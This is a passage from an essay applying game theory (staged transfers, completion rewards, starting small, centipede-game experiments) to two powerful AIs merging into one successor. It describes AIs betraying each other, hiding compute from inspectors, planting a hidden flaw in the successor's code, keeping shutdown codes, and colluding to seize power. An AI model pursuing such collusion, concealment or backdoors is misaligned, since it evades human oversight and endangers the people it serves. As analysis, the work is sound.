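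Inspection helps if it shows that B is a real reciprocator. A selfish A that is certain of this delivers at the first nine steps and betrays B only at the tenth. If inspection shows that both sides are trustworthy, neither needs a false reputation, because each wants to finish as long as the other does. When the last step is indivisible, this kind of certainty helps far more than doubt, which at most brings two selfish rivals to the point where one could destroy the other.

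Inspection is worst for two selfish AIs when it reveals only their goals. If A could also verify that B will keep running the code A has read, B could bind itself to deliver, and its selfishness would no longer matter. Without that check, A learns that B would like to cheat and has no assurance that it can't. Inspecting present-day neural networks might well not reveal even their goals, since nobody can yet read a complete set of goals from a network's parameters. In that case, each AI would still have considerable doubt about the other's goals, and the cooperation that depends on that doubt would survive.

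A rival's history can also remove the doubt. In *False Reputation in a Society of Players*, Jackson and Kalai (1997) studied many groups that play the same long game in turn, with each group seeing how the earlier ones played. They argue that false reputations must die out over time. The last two powerful AIs would merge only once, but copies of each might have made many smaller deals before then, and a rival that could read the records would see how those deals had ended.

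## What if there is no last step, or only a very small one?

Backward induction needs a last step to start from. Two rivals could plan an endless sequence of ever smaller steps, or they could keep a last step but make it too small to be worth cheating on. An endless sequence can work in theory even for agents that are entirely selfish and know this about each other. A tiny last step works only if at least one of them ignores very small gains. Either way, the agents must be able to divide whatever they hand over into very small pieces.

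### Halving what is left

Suppose A and B start with 100 units each, and at every step each hands over half of what it has left: 50 units, then 25, then 12.5, and so on. The values are the same as before, and neither side delivers anything more after a betrayal. Later gains count for less because the sequence takes time. The present value of a payoff one step later is the payoff multiplied by the *discount factor* δ, a number between 0 and 1. Let δ be 0.9.

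At step 1, a side that withholds its 50 units gains 12.5, but it loses the gains from every later step. Step 2 would have brought it 12.5, which is worth 11.25 at step 1. Step 3 would have brought 6.25, worth about 5.1, and so on. These losses add up to about 20.5, so delivering is better.

| Step | Units each side delivers | Temptation | Discounted gains still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 12.5 | 20.5 |
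| 2 | 25 | 6.25 | 10.2 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 0.78 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 0.098 | 0.024 | 0.040 |

The temptation and the later gains shrink at the same rate, so delivering is the better choice at step 1,000 for the same reason as at step 1. Backward induction can't start because there is no last step.

Other schedules of this kind work too. Let ρ be the size of each step divided by the size of the one before. At a step of s units, the temptation is 0.25s and the discounted later gains are

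0.5s × δρ / (1 − δρ)

The later gains are at least as large as the temptation when δρ is at least 1/3. With halving and a discount factor of 0.9, δρ is 0.45, so this condition is met.

A more cautious pair could start with 10 units and make each step 10 per cent smaller than the last. A victim at step 1 would then lose 2.5 instead of 12.5. But each side would still hold 35 units after ten steps, and its gain from the whole merger would have a present value of 26.3, compared with 45.5 under halving.

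### Cooperation that can only rise

Lockwood and Thomas, in whose model cooperation can rise but never fall, worked out in general when such schedules are stable. Write π(c, c′) for what a player earns in a period when its own level of cooperation is c and the other's is c′. A higher level always costs the player that chooses it and benefits the other. If c_t is the level that both should reach in period t, neither player gains by cheating as long as, in every period,

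π(c_{t−1}, c_t) / (1 − δ) ≤ π(c_t, c_t) + δπ(c_{t+1}, c_{t+1}) + δ²π(c_{t+2}, c_{t+2}) + …

The left side is the payoff from cheating. The cheat stays at its old level while the other player moves up as planned, and then both stop. Since the other player cannot move back down, the cheat earns the same amount in every later period, and dividing by 1 − δ gives the present value of these payoffs. The right side is the payoff from keeping to the schedule.

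The condition fails in any period when cooperation would reach its final level, because an agent that cheated then would avoid the burden of the last increase for ever and lose nothing. Cooperation in the model therefore has to keep rising.

In the best schedule for both players, keeping to the schedule and cheating are equally good in every period. If keeping to it were better in some period, the players could raise that period's level a little, which would bring benefits forward and give each of them more to lose by cheating in earlier periods.

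How far cooperation can rise depends on the payoffs. If they change in a straight line up to a ceiling, as in the merger, the discount factor has to be above the ratio of the giver's loss per unit to the other side's gain, which in the merger is 0.25/0.75, or 1/3. The best schedule then approaches full cooperation; otherwise, no cooperation is possible.

With a discount factor of 0.9, each step in the best schedule is about 37 per cent of the size of the one before. A and B would each have handed over 63 units after one step, 86 after two and 95 after three. If a unit held by the successor were worth only 0.55 to each side, each would lose 0.45 on every unit it handed over and gain 0.55 on every unit the other handed over, a ratio of about 0.82. The merger would still be possible because this ratio is below the discount factor, but the first step could be no larger than about 9 units, and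 a schedule that halved the step size each time would fail.

### Stopping short of full cooperation

When payoffs are smooth curves, cooperation stops short of the best level, however patient the players are. In an example from Lockwood and Thomas, each player earns

π(c, c′) = −c²/2 + c′

in every period. If both choose the same level, they do best at 1, where each earns 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.8, the best stable schedule starts at 0.4, rises to 0.5 and then to about 0.56, and approaches 0.8 without ever getting there.

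Suppose both players were at 0.99 and were due to move to 1. The move would raise each player's payoff by only 0.00005 per period, because the curve is nearly flat at the top. A player that stayed at 0.99 while the other moved would save almost 0.01 per period, about 200 times as much. Close to the top, the joint gain from a small step depends on the square of the distance left, while the saving from skipping the step depends on the distance itself. Economists call the gain second-order and the temptation to skip the step first-order. No promise of further steps can make up the difference, because hardly anything remains to be gained.

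The stopping point is where the ratio of cost to benefit equals the discount factor. At level c, a small increase costs a player c per unit, and the other player's next increase brings it 1 per unit, one period later. Once c is above the discount factor of 0.8, each increase would have to be larger than the last to keep the players from cheating, and the level cannot settle at a limit if the increases keep growing.

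The loss in this example is small. At a level of 0.8, each player earns 0.48 per period, or 96 per cent of the maximum. Lockwood and Thomas prove that the loss disappears as the discount factor approaches 1.

A and B would face the smooth case if the successor had less use for each additional unit of compute. Suppose the value to each side of another unit starts at 0.75 and falls gradually as the successor grows. The two sides would ideally continue until the value reached 0.5, since below that they lose more than they gain. With a discount factor of 0.9, the schedule stops when the value reaches about 0.526. The originals would keep the units between those two points, which would have added little value.

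### Instalments and the cost of checking

The merger closely resembles a group paying for something that benefits all its members, such as a park. *Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project* (Marx and Matthews, 2000) models this as a game in which each player can contribute any amount in any period. In one version with two players, a player who contributes one unit loses 1, and both players, including the contributor, gain between 0.5 and 1. The merger is this game with a gain of 0.75 for each player.

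Marx and Matthews found that patient players with similar preferences can almost complete the project if the horizon is long. In some equilibria the time they need shrinks to zero as the periods get shorter. But if the players know which period is the last and completion brings no extra reward, contributions unravel as they do in the ten-step merger.

A sequence can also end without a known last step if chance decides when it stops. Pitchford and Snyder (2004), in *A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment*, consider a seller whose work benefits a buyer whether or not the buyer pays, with no court to enforce payment. If the seller had to do all the work first, it would do none. In their solution, the seller invests a little at each step, the buyer repays the cost, and a public lottery then ends the dealings with a fixed probability. The sequence will almost certainly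 end eventually, but neither side knows in advance which step will be the last.

In their numerical example, an investment of k is worth 2√k to the buyer, so the ideal total is 1, and the lottery ends the dealings 10 per cent of the time. The first instalment is about 0.20, the second 0.11 and the third 0.08. The total reaches 0.49 after five instalments and approaches 0.81. On average the two parties achieve 90 per cent of the possible gains, largely because the first instalments are the biggest and most valuable.

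For A and B, a 10 per cent chance of breakdown after each step has the same effect on incentives as a discount factor of 0.9. They could even agree to create this risk by lottery. Under halving, they would then have a 47 per cent chance of stopping while each still held more than one unit. With a 1 per cent chance of breakdown after each step, this falls to about 6 per cent. But they would still have to divide the units very finely, because another step must always be possible.

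Pitchford and Snyder call it crucial that watching and repaying each instalment costs nothing. A fixed cost per step would eventually exceed the gains from the remaining steps. Suppose A and B each pay 0.1 to check every delivery. Under halving, step 8 brings each side about 0.195, but step 9 would bring slightly less than 0.1, so neither side would want it. Both can work this out beforehand, which makes step 8 a known last step with a temptation of about 0.1. Cooperation then fails at step 8 and, by the same reasoning, at every earlier step.

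AIs might be able to check deliveries using very few resources, but every physical inspection uses some. Even a tiny fixed amount per inspection is enough to restore a last step, because the gains from successive steps shrink towards zero and eventually fall below that amount.

### Ignoring very small gains

A fixed cost is less of a problem if the agents do not care about tiny amounts. Pitchford and Snyder say that even a finite sequence may hold if the players are slightly altruistic, as when a builder hammers in the last nail for free.

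The economist Roy Radner used a similar idea in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (1980). In an *approximate equilibrium*, or ε-equilibrium, no player could gain more than a small amount ε by changing its plan. In a Nash equilibrium, ε is zero. Radner studied firms that could form a cartel to keep prices high in an industry with a known end. If the firms accept coming close to their best response, they can sustain the cartel for any given length of time, as long as the industry lasts long enough relative to the number of firms. With many firms and a short life, every equilibrium is close to ordinary competition. A merger between two AIs is a favourable case because it has only two players.

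Radner measured a gain by its value at the start of the game. Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2002), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, measured it when the player could take it. The difference matters if the last step is large. In the earlier access-code example, a side gained 50 by keeping its code while the other gave its code up. If this happens at step 100 and the discount factor is 0.9, the gain is worth only about 0.0015 at the start. An agent might well ignore that when it plans, but at step 100 it can gain the full 50. Mailath and colleagues' test suits a merger better because nothing binds an agent to its original plan.

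Martin and Schlag (2020), in *Split it up to Create Incentives*, object that Pitchford and Snyder's method needs infinitely many parts and never delivers the whole good. In Martin and Schlag's method, players take turns handing over small parts, and a player cheats only if it gains more than a small threshold, ε, at that point. The method needs both the splitting and the threshold, because without the threshold the last mover would still prefer to keep its contribution, and without splitting a player could gain far more than ε by withholding a single large contribution.

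Their method works backward from a very small last contribution. One of their examples is a ferryman who wants to be paid before crossing the river and a passenger who wants to pay afterwards. The ferryman can take the passenger across, collect the fare at the dock and only then open the gate to let the passenger off. Opening the gate takes almost no effort, so he does it. The passenger expects this and pays, and the ferryman expects payment and sets out.

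Earlier contributions can be larger because more depends on them. In Martin and Schlag's version of the buyer and seller, with a threshold of 1 per cent of the total gain, the trade takes 50 rounds if all contributions are equal, but only 18 if each is as large as the incentives allow.

The saving is greater still in the merger. If there is no discounting and each side ignores gains of up to ε, the last step can be 4ε units, because the temptation is a quarter of the step's size. Each earlier step can be three times as large as the one after it.

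| Threshold ε | Last step, in units | Equal steps needed | Shrinking steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 250 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 2,500 | 8 |
| 0.001 | 0.004 | 25,000 | 10 |

With a threshold of 0.1, A and B could complete the merger in six steps, each delivering 51.6 units, then 32.4, 10.8, 3.6, 1.2 and finally 0.4. But the start would be much riskier than in the ten-step merger, because a side betrayed at step 1 loses 12.9 instead of 2.5.

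Even if the threshold were only a billionth of a unit of value, 23 steps would be enough, provided compute could be divided that finely. But if the threshold is exactly zero, no number of steps works, so the argument depends on whether real agents have a threshold above zero.

Martin and Schlag give several reasons why people pass up a small gain from cheating. A person may dislike breaking a promise, feel embarrassed to look greedy, hope for future dealings, or find it too much trouble to work out whether cheating would benefit them. Embarrassment and future dealings may matter little to the last two powerful AIs. Effort is a more promising reason, because even an AI would need resources to plan a betrayal and hide it from inspectors. If B would lose more than 0.1 by hiding the last 0.4 units, it does better to deliver them, even if it counts every fraction of a gain.

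In Martin and Schlag's model, it is enough for the player who moves last to have a threshold, as long as the other player knows about it. If A thinks that B will take any gain, however small, A has no reason to make the delivery that comes before B's last one.

### Can the agents divide everything they own?

Compute is the easiest thing for A and B to divide. Suppose each unit is 1,000 processors, so that each side starts with 100,000. Under halving, each has fewer than two processors left after 16 steps. The halving cannot continue past a single processor, so there is a last step after all. Two perfectly selfish agents with common knowledge of this would never begin. But a side that keeps its last processor while the other delivers gains only 0.00025. A very small threshold is enough to outweigh that gain, so a short finite schedule is more practical for compute than an endless one.

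They could divide the last processor further by sharing its time. The successor might use it for half of each day, then for three quarters, and so on. But as long as the processor stayed in B's building, B could take it back at any moment, so this would not be a real handover.

Being able to take something back can help sustain cooperation. In an earlier version of their paper, from 1999, Lockwood and Thomas let players reduce their cooperation by a small percentage in each period. This makes cheating more profitable, because the cheat can withdraw some of what it has already given. But the victim can do the same, which makes the punishment harsher, and they found that this second effect is larger. A and B could therefore build a successor that returns a small share of each side's compute on request. The merger would be safer while it was under way, but neither side would have given up its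 resources for good.

The time needed depends mostly on how long each inspection takes. Halving leaves each side with less than one unit after seven steps, which take a week if each check takes a day, or seven months if each check requires a month-long audit. Halving also requires a discount factor of at least 2/3 per step. That would hardly be a problem over a day, but over a month an AI might reasonably fear that an accident, a new invention or a third party would end the merger first.

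An endless schedule has a more basic problem with shutdown, because neither original ever hands over its last piece of compute. Even a small remainder might be enough to run, or at least store, a copy of A or B. The two agents would keep getting weaker, but the merger would never be complete.

This matters most if much of the benefit comes only at the end. Lockwood and Thomas give an example in which each player's payoff jumps when the other reaches full cooperation. Since cooperation never reaches its limit, the jump never happens, however patient the players are. Their average payoff approaches 0.5, while full cooperation would give them 1.5. Peace between A and B may work the same way. If each has to guard against the other until the other has disarmed completely, neither saves anything by disarming almost completely.

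Control over the successor is harder to divide than compute is. A and B might each begin with a veto over everything it does, then give up their vetoes one subject at a time, starting with routine matters such as cooling and repairs. Eventually they would reach the veto over changes to the successor's goals, which may be worth more than all the others combined. A voting system has a similar problem. Under simple majority rule, a side loses little when its share falls from 90 to 60 per cent, but nearly everything when it falls from 51 to 49.

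Changing the order does not solve the problem of weapons and access codes. Martin and Schlag's method might suggest that A and B deal with these early, while each still has plenty of compute to withhold. But the threat to withhold compute works only if the victim still controls it after a betrayal, and a side that can seize all 200 units does not need further deliveries.

A lottery may be another way to divide a shutdown code, because the probability that the code works can take any value. Suppose A and B each put their code through a lottery that leaves it working with a probability of 30 per cent, and neither learns the result. Later they destroy both codes. Suppose an attacker ends with nothing if the victim's code still works. If an attack fails because the attacker's own code doesn't work, both sides return to the standoff, which is worth 120 to each. A completed merger is worth 150.

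If B keeps its working code while A enters the lottery, B can attack and expect 0.7 × 200 = 140, because A's code will be dead 70 per cent of the time. If B also enters the lottery but keeps its code when A destroys its own, an attack succeeds 30 per cent of the time, and B expects 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 120 = 144. Both payoffs are less than 150. In this example, any probability between 25 and 37.5 per cent would make both steps safe, and neither side would need to ignore small gains.

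The lottery works only under strict conditions. B must be unable to test its code in secret. Otherwise, if B found that the code worked, it could wait until A had destroyed its own code and then take all 200 units. B must also have no spare code, and a failed attack must leave it worse off. Both sides would have to trust the machine that runs the lottery, and either might try to tamper with it. If B were left with 120 units instead of nothing after A won a counterattack, B would expect 176 from attacking at the first step, and the scheme would fail.

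## When would an AI gain more by finishing the merger than by betraying it?

If finishing the merger gave A and B each something extra that a cheat would miss, they would need neither an endless schedule, which has no last step to cheat on, nor a tiny last step, which leaves little to gain by cheating. The last step would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma, so the prospect of cheating there would not unravel the earlier steps.

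### A reward for finishing

Suppose each side gets a reward b if both deliver at all ten steps, and no reward otherwise. The final totals at step 10 are then:

| | B delivers | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A delivers** | 150 + b, 150 + b | 142.5, 152.5 |
| **A withholds** | 152.5, 142.5 | 145, 145 |

If B delivers, A gets 150 + b by delivering, where b is the reward, and 152.5 by withholding, so A does better to deliver when b is above 2.5. If B withholds, A still does better to withhold. A reward above 2.5 therefore makes the last step a stag hunt.

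A must also be confident enough that B will deliver. With b = 4, delivering gains A 1.5 if B delivers (154 against 152.5) and costs it 2.5 if B withholds (142.5 against 145). If p is the probability that B delivers, delivering is at least as good when

1.5p ≥ 2.5(1 − p)

which gives p ≥ 0.625. The same calculation for any reward above 2.5 gives a required probability of 2.5/b.

Making the last step smaller now matters because it leaves the reward unchanged but reduces both the temptation and the victim's loss to 0.25 for each unit in the step.

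| Last step | Reward must exceed | Probability needed if b = 4 | Probability needed if b = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 2.5 | 62.5% | 4.2% |
| 1 unit | 0.25 | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 units | 0.025 | 0.6% | 0.04% |
| Weapons or access codes | 50 | None is enough | 92% |

The last row shows the indivisible step, where a side that keeps its means of attack can seize all 200 units from a side that gives them up. If B disarms, A gets 150 + b by disarming too and 200 by staying armed, so A gains more by disarming only if b is above 50. With b = 60, A gains 10 by disarming if B also disarms, but loses the 120 it would have in an armed standoff if B does not. Disarming is therefore worthwhile for A only if 10p ≥ 120(1 − p), where p is the probability that B disarms, so p must be at least about 0.92.

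The figure of 120 is based on an armed standoff that reduces each side's payoff by 30. Suppose instead that the standoff causes no such loss and that the last 10 units of compute change hands together with the weapons. If both hold back, each has 145. The condition is then 10p ≥ 145(1 − p). The required probability rises to 145/155, or about 0.94, because A has more to lose by disarming when a standoff is less harmful.

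### A second way for the game to end

With a reward of 4, backward induction gives a different answer. After nine honest steps, both sides can finish and get 154 each, or both can withhold and get 145 each. Both outcomes are credible because each side's choice is its best reply to the other's. So they can plan to finish if both have delivered at every earlier step, and to withhold otherwise.

A side that withholds at step 9 while its partner delivers ends with 147.5, but it can expect 154 if it delivers. Delivering is also better at every earlier step, back to step 1, where a side that withholds would end with 107.5.

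*Finitely Repeated Games* (Benoit and Krishna, 1985) proves that, under weak conditions, a long enough repeated game with a known end has subgame-perfect equilibria whose average payoffs come arbitrarily close to any possible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. The main condition is that a single round has more than one equilibrium, with a better and a worse payoff for each player. Players cooperate in earlier rounds because betrayal would lead to the worse equilibrium at the end. A prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so the theorem does not cover a game that repeats it ten times.

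The merger with a reward is nine prisoner's dilemmas followed by a stag hunt. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) treats any long game as a repeated game followed by an "end-game". When the repeated game is a prisoner's dilemma, patient players in a long game can sustain cooperation if each would lose more from a bad end-game than they would gain by cheating in one round. In the merger, the loss is 9 (154 minus 145) and the gain from cheating is 2.5.

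On this account, doubt about a rival's motives and indifference to tiny gains also work by giving the game a second way to end. A small chance that each player will stop caring about the results near the end is enough, which Benoît and Krishna describe as allowing for "senility".

They also show that players may not cooperate even when a game could go on for ever. In their example, mutual cooperation brings each player 2, a lone cooperator loses 3, and the chance that the game continues falls towards one half. If a lone defector gets 5, nobody ever cooperates, because defecting brings 3 more than cooperating, while at a continuation chance of one half, all future cooperation is worth only 2. If a lone defector gets 4 and nothing else changes, patient players can cooperate.

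Carrying out a threat to play the worse equilibrium also hurts the side that made it. After a betrayal, both players might prefer to forget the threat and agree on the better ending. If they expect to do this, the threat deters nobody. *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games* (Benoit and Krishna, 1993) studies which equilibria survive this possibility. Renegotiation can destroy cooperation but does not always do so, because as the game gets longer, the surviving payoffs approach either a single point or a connected range of efficient outcomes, where no player can gain without another losing.

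How badly it would damage the merger depends on what earns the reward. Suppose only a complete transfer does, and B withholds at step 9. B then holds 20 units at step 10. Keeping them all gains it 5, which is more than the reward of 4, so B would not finish, and A has nothing to gain by forgiving it. The threat to stop is therefore credible. (With a reward above 5, B might hand over all 20 units at the end, but it would then be no better off than if it had never cheated.)

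Now suppose the reward comes from disarmament alone. B can keep its 10 units and still offer to disarm, and A would lose the reward by refusing. That makes A's threat to call everything off over 10 missing units much weaker.

### What only a complete merger brings

The most natural source of a reward is the savings that Dai expected from a merger, such as less bargaining and contract enforcement. Some of these savings grow gradually as the originals hand over their compute, but others come only once there is no second agent. If B survives with 10 units, the joint successor still has to watch it and negotiate with it. A reward of 2.5 is less than 2 per cent of the 150 that the merger is worth to each side, so savings of this second kind could well be large enough to deter betrayal at a small last step.

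The rewards of finishing the merger do much less to protect a large last step. A traitor that seizes all 200 units also has no rival left to watch or bargain with. If being rid of a second agent is worth 60, it adds 60 to the value of both the merger and a successful betrayal. B then compares 210 from merging with 260 from betraying, so its temptation is still 50. To protect the indivisible step, the reward has to be something that B cannot take by force. It might be knowledge that A can destroy before B gets hold of it, or the goodwill of others who refuse to deal with traitors, if any others are left.

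The temptation to betray also depends on how much an agent values having more. In recent debates about whether humans could make deals with hostile AIs, some participants point out that humans need not offer a large share of everything to an AI with diminishing returns to resources. The same reasoning applies between A and B. Suppose an honest finish gives an agent 150 units, while an attack at the last step gives it 200 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. An agent that values every unit equally prefers the honest finish if the attack has more than a 25 per cent chance of failing, since 75 per cent of 200 is 150. An agent whose satisfaction grows with the square root of its total prefers the honest finish if that chance is more than about 13 per cent.

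But diminishing returns also make A more averse to being betrayed. Suppose A can either disarm or settle for an agreed standoff worth 120. If A values every unit equally, it disarms when it is at least 80 per cent sure that B will do the same. If A values an outcome at the square root of its units, it has to be about 89 per cent sure. An AI with diminishing returns is therefore a safer partner, but it is harder to persuade to take the last step.

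### The cost of starting a fight

Betrayal might also start a conflict in which the traitor loses more than it gains. This is plausible when the last step is 10 units. If B keeps those units, it faces a successor with 190. The 10 units are worth 10 to B if it keeps them, but 15 to the two sides together if the successor has them. A successor that gives both sides' goals equal weight therefore has a reason to recover the units as long as doing so uses up less than 5 in total value. B would then end with slightly less than 150 and would have gained nothing by withholding the units.

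At the indivisible step, B would gain more by finishing the merger only if it would lose more than 50 in a fight, which is a quarter of everything it hopes to seize. A war between two armed equals might easily be that destructive, but B would strike after A had disarmed, when betrayal is most tempting and A could no longer do much damage.

Some people who discuss whether several AIs could seize power together expect the AIs to avoid this moment. Each would try to keep some bargaining power afterwards instead of relying on promises, although this might be hard to arrange without a government's help. Two AIs that did this would stop at the armed standoff and never complete a merger.

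### A successor that makes withholding pointless

The proposer of the four-step plan claimed that any deviation could be made to help the opposing side. An older idea for a secure merger shows how a design might come close to this. A and B program the successor to pursue their compromise only if both of them deliver. If only one delivers, the successor acts exactly as that agent would have acted.

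If only one AI delivers in the single handover of 100 units, it now loses nothing, because the successor uses the delivered units entirely for that AI's goals. The AI that defects gets nothing from them.

| | B delivers | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A delivers** | 150, 150 | 100, 100 |
| **A withholds** | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |

A can only gain by delivering, however little it trusts B. Advocates of this approach also have a more general version, in which each player names a joint plan and a fallback. If both name the same plan, the joint machine carries it out. Otherwise, it carries out the fallbacks. The players can then support any outcome that gives each of them at least its *security level*, which is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other does. In the merger, the security level is 100 and the compromise brings 150.

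Small steps would then be unnecessary. One critic of gradual transfer argued that the two sides can hand over everything at once if no part of the handover is at risk, and that a gradual transfer would still leave any vulnerable part exposed to treachery.

The successor also needs a rule for partial deliveries. Suppose A delivers all its units, and B delivers 90 and keeps 10. The successor could ignore the shortfall, use each side's units for that side alone, or use everything it holds for A.

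| What the successor does | B's total | A's total |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues the compromise anyway | 152.5 | 142.5 |
| Uses each side's units for that side alone | 100 | 100 |
| Uses everything for A | 10 | 190 |

Under the harshest rule, A gains when B deviates, as the proposer wanted. But this also gives A a reason to make B look guilty, since A would get 190 instead of 150 if it could sabotage B's last delivery or falsify the count. Under the milder rule, A loses 50 when B falls short, so it has a reason to help B deliver. The milder rule therefore seems better for two agents that distrust each other.

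The milder rule in effect creates a completion reward of 50 by postponing all the gains from the merger to the end. The drawback is that the successor can do no shared work for A and B until the transfer is complete.

The rule is also wasteful once B has cheated, because it brings the two sides 200 in total, while the compromise would still bring them 295. If A had promised to apply the rule, B might therefore expect A to relent. A promise built into the successor is more credible because both sides inspected the successor's code during construction.

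This works only if the successor notices the shortfall. Suppose B hides 10 units and the successor finds them with probability q. Under the milder rule, B expects 100q + 152.5(1 − q), compared with 150 for an honest finish, so a detection chance of about 5 per cent is enough to deter hiding. Keeping weapons is harder to deter. B gets 200 if it succeeds and 100 if the successor discovers and stops it in time, so the chance of being stopped must be at least 50 per cent. The successor would also need to be strong enough to stop B, which only moves the dangerous step earlier.

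### A way to cheat that nobody foresaw

These probabilities cover only the kinds of cheating the designers thought of. The objector to the four-step plan expected every deal to bring some new form of cheating, so he took it as a bad sign when he could find none.

Somebody has to confirm that a transfer has happened and can't be reversed, and anyone still loyal to A or B might lie about this. Some of A's assets may also be impossible to deliver in pieces or to inspect, such as privileges that independent parties have granted A or obligations they owe it. For example, a successor could hold every processor A ever owned while A's former allies went on serving A's old goals.

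A hidden flaw in the successor would be worse still. Suppose that during construction B plants one that makes the successor serve B alone once the transfer is complete. B then wants to finish the merger as much as an honest partner would, so a larger reward for finishing would not deter it. Preventing this betrayal depends entirely on inspecting the successor's code.

The proposer trusted an AI to devise a secure process, but B is also an AI and can use the same ability to find a flaw in that process. Neither side can settle in advance which task is easier.

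Still, A does not have to rule out every possible trick before merging. Suppose A believes that B has an unforeseen way to take everything with probability u, and will otherwise be honest. A expects 150(1 − u) from the merger and has 100 without it, so the merger is worth the risk if u is below one third. If A has already reached the final standoff and can keep 120 by staying there, u has to be below one fifth. But u is hard to estimate because A cannot describe the trick. A careful search that finds nothing lowers the estimate, but perhaps not by much if B is the better engineer.

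### Which steps should be small

If B has a trick in reserve, A would like B to use it while little is at stake. The economist Joel Watson's *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999) models two partners who are unsure of each other's motives. They jointly set the stakes of their relationship over time, and each decides whether to cooperate or betray. According to Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, this article and one Watson published in 2002 both show that partners who start small can always achieve lasting cooperation if both are of the good type, however unlikely good types were at the beginning.

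The stakes must not rise too quickly. A manager who gives a new employee small tasks hopes that a dishonest one will shirk them. But if important tasks will soon follow, a dishonest employee does better to behave well and wait for them.

Hua and Watson make this precise in a model with one doubtful partner. In period k, the manager sets the stakes at a level αₖ between 0 and 1. If the employee cooperates, each gets αₖ. If the employee betrays, the relationship ends and the employee gets αₖx, where only the employee knows x. When x is low enough, the employee prefers to cooperate for ever. An employee with a higher x will betray sooner or later, and is indifferent between doing so now and in the next period when

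αₖx = αₖ + δαₖ₊₁x

This employee therefore prefers to wait only if the stakes grow by a factor of more than (x − 1)/(δx) per period. In one of their numerical examples, δ is about 0.905 and the bad types have values of x between about 11.5 and 30. The most tempted type will betray now only if the stakes grow by no more than about 6.8 per cent per period, while the limit for the least tempted bad type is about 0.9 per cent.

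The same comparison gives a surprising answer for the merger. A completed step brings B 0.5 per unit, and a betrayal brings 0.75. Without discounting, a selfish B that expects A to continue is indifferent between betraying at a step of s units and waiting for the next step, of s′ units, when

0.75s = 0.5s + 0.75s′

which means that s′ is a third of s. B betrays now only if the next step is less than a third as large. If the steps are equal or growing, it waits. The difference is that a betrayal in Hua and Watson's example is worth as much as 11.5 to 30 periods of cooperation at the same stakes, while in the merger it is worth only 1.5 steps. B loses too much by leaving early, so small first steps will not make it reveal itself.

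Small early steps still limit the damage if B is reckless or the inspections don't work. But the reward for finishing deters betrayal only if the last step is small. With b = 4, the last step has to be smaller than 16 units even if A is certain that B will deliver. A sensible schedule would therefore start and end with small steps, for example 5, 15, 40, 30, 9 and then 1 unit.

The margin in favour of finishing is smallest at the 30-unit step, where the temptation to betray is 7.5 and the gains still to come are 9, including the reward of 4. At the last step, A needs to see only a 6.3 per cent chance that B will deliver. If B were selfish, placed no value on the reward and expected A to keep delivering, it would do best to deliver the first 60 units and betray A at the 30-unit step. B would end with 152.5 and A with 122.5, so A would still be better off than if it had never begun.

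No such arrangement exposes a B that is waiting for A to disarm, because that B hopes to end with 200 and could never get more than 152.5 by betraying A over compute.

### Changing the schedule on the way

A schedule that would work if it were fixed may fail if the partners can revise it. Hua and Watson describe two ways this happens. In one of their examples, every bad type betrays in the first period. An employee who cooperates in that period must therefore be good, so the manager would like to jump straight to the highest stakes instead of raising them slowly over 30 periods. But a bad employee who foresees the jump will also cooperate in the first period, so cooperation no longer shows that an employee is good.

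In another example, no bad type betrays until the stakes reach their maximum in period 30. As that period approaches, the manager has more and more reason to stall by repeating an earlier period in which everyone still cooperates.

To rule out both problems, they look for equilibria in which the manager never gains by revising the schedule in either way. As the periods get shorter, these equilibria converge on a single path, in which the stakes start small and rise gradually to the maximum. Watson had found that a strong condition of this kind also selects starting small when both partners are unsure of each other, as A and B would be. The stakes then rise faster and the types separate sooner than when only one partner is unsure.

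A and B would also have reasons to jump ahead after three of the ten equal steps. Each would have seen the other deliver three times, and handing over the remaining 70 units at once would save them six inspections. But the temptation at that handover would be 17.5, far more than a reward of 4. A selfish B that expected such an offer would have even more reason to deliver at the first three steps.

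Stalling does little harm when only compute is left to transfer. If A is nervous about the last 10 units, it can propose dividing them further. Because the reward is fixed, each smaller last step is safer than the one it replaces, and the only drawback is more inspections. Neither side has this option at the indivisible step. Even with a reward of 60, a side that is less than about 92 per cent sure of its partner does better to stay armed for now, and it will face the same choice the next day unless it learns something new about its partner.

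The two sides could program the successor to accept deliveries only on the agreed dates, which would prevent them from rushing the handover. But if both wanted to change the dates, they could build another successor with whatever they had not yet handed over.

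## What do people do in games with a known end and growing stakes?

People who play such games for money usually start by cooperating, although backward induction implies they should defect at once. With experience most defect earlier, but the change is slow, and some people never defect first. In experiments on starting small, small first stakes raised the players' joint earnings in some settings and lowered them in others.

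### The centipede game for cash

McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, paid people to play Rosenthal's centipede game. The shortest version has four moves and starts with pots of 40 and 10 cents. The player who takes gets the larger pot, and each pass doubles both pots.

| Move | Who decides | Taker gets | Other player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First player | $0.40 | $0.10 |
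| 2 | Second player | $0.80 | $0.20 |
| 3 | First player | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| 4 | Second player | $3.20 | $0.80 |

If the second player passes at move 4, the first player gets $6.40 and the second $1.60. Under backward induction, the first player again takes on the first move.

Hardly anyone played that way. EconPort's *The Centipede Game* reports that 7 per cent of four-move games ended at the first move, compared with 1 per cent of six-move games and 15 per cent of games in a version with higher payoffs. *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You*, a 1994 article in Caltech's magazine *Engineering & Science*, adds that only one of the 138 subjects took the money at every opportunity. Nine passed even at move 4, which halved their own payoff. The subjects were undergraduates, and none played the same opponent twice. Later games in a session tended to end sooner, because people who had lost out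 before took the money earlier.

Passing at the first move is a reasonable gamble. The first player gives up 40 cents by passing. If the second player then takes, the first player gets 20 cents, but if the second player passes, the first player can get $1.60 at move 3. Passing is worthwhile if the chance that the second player passes is at least one in seven.

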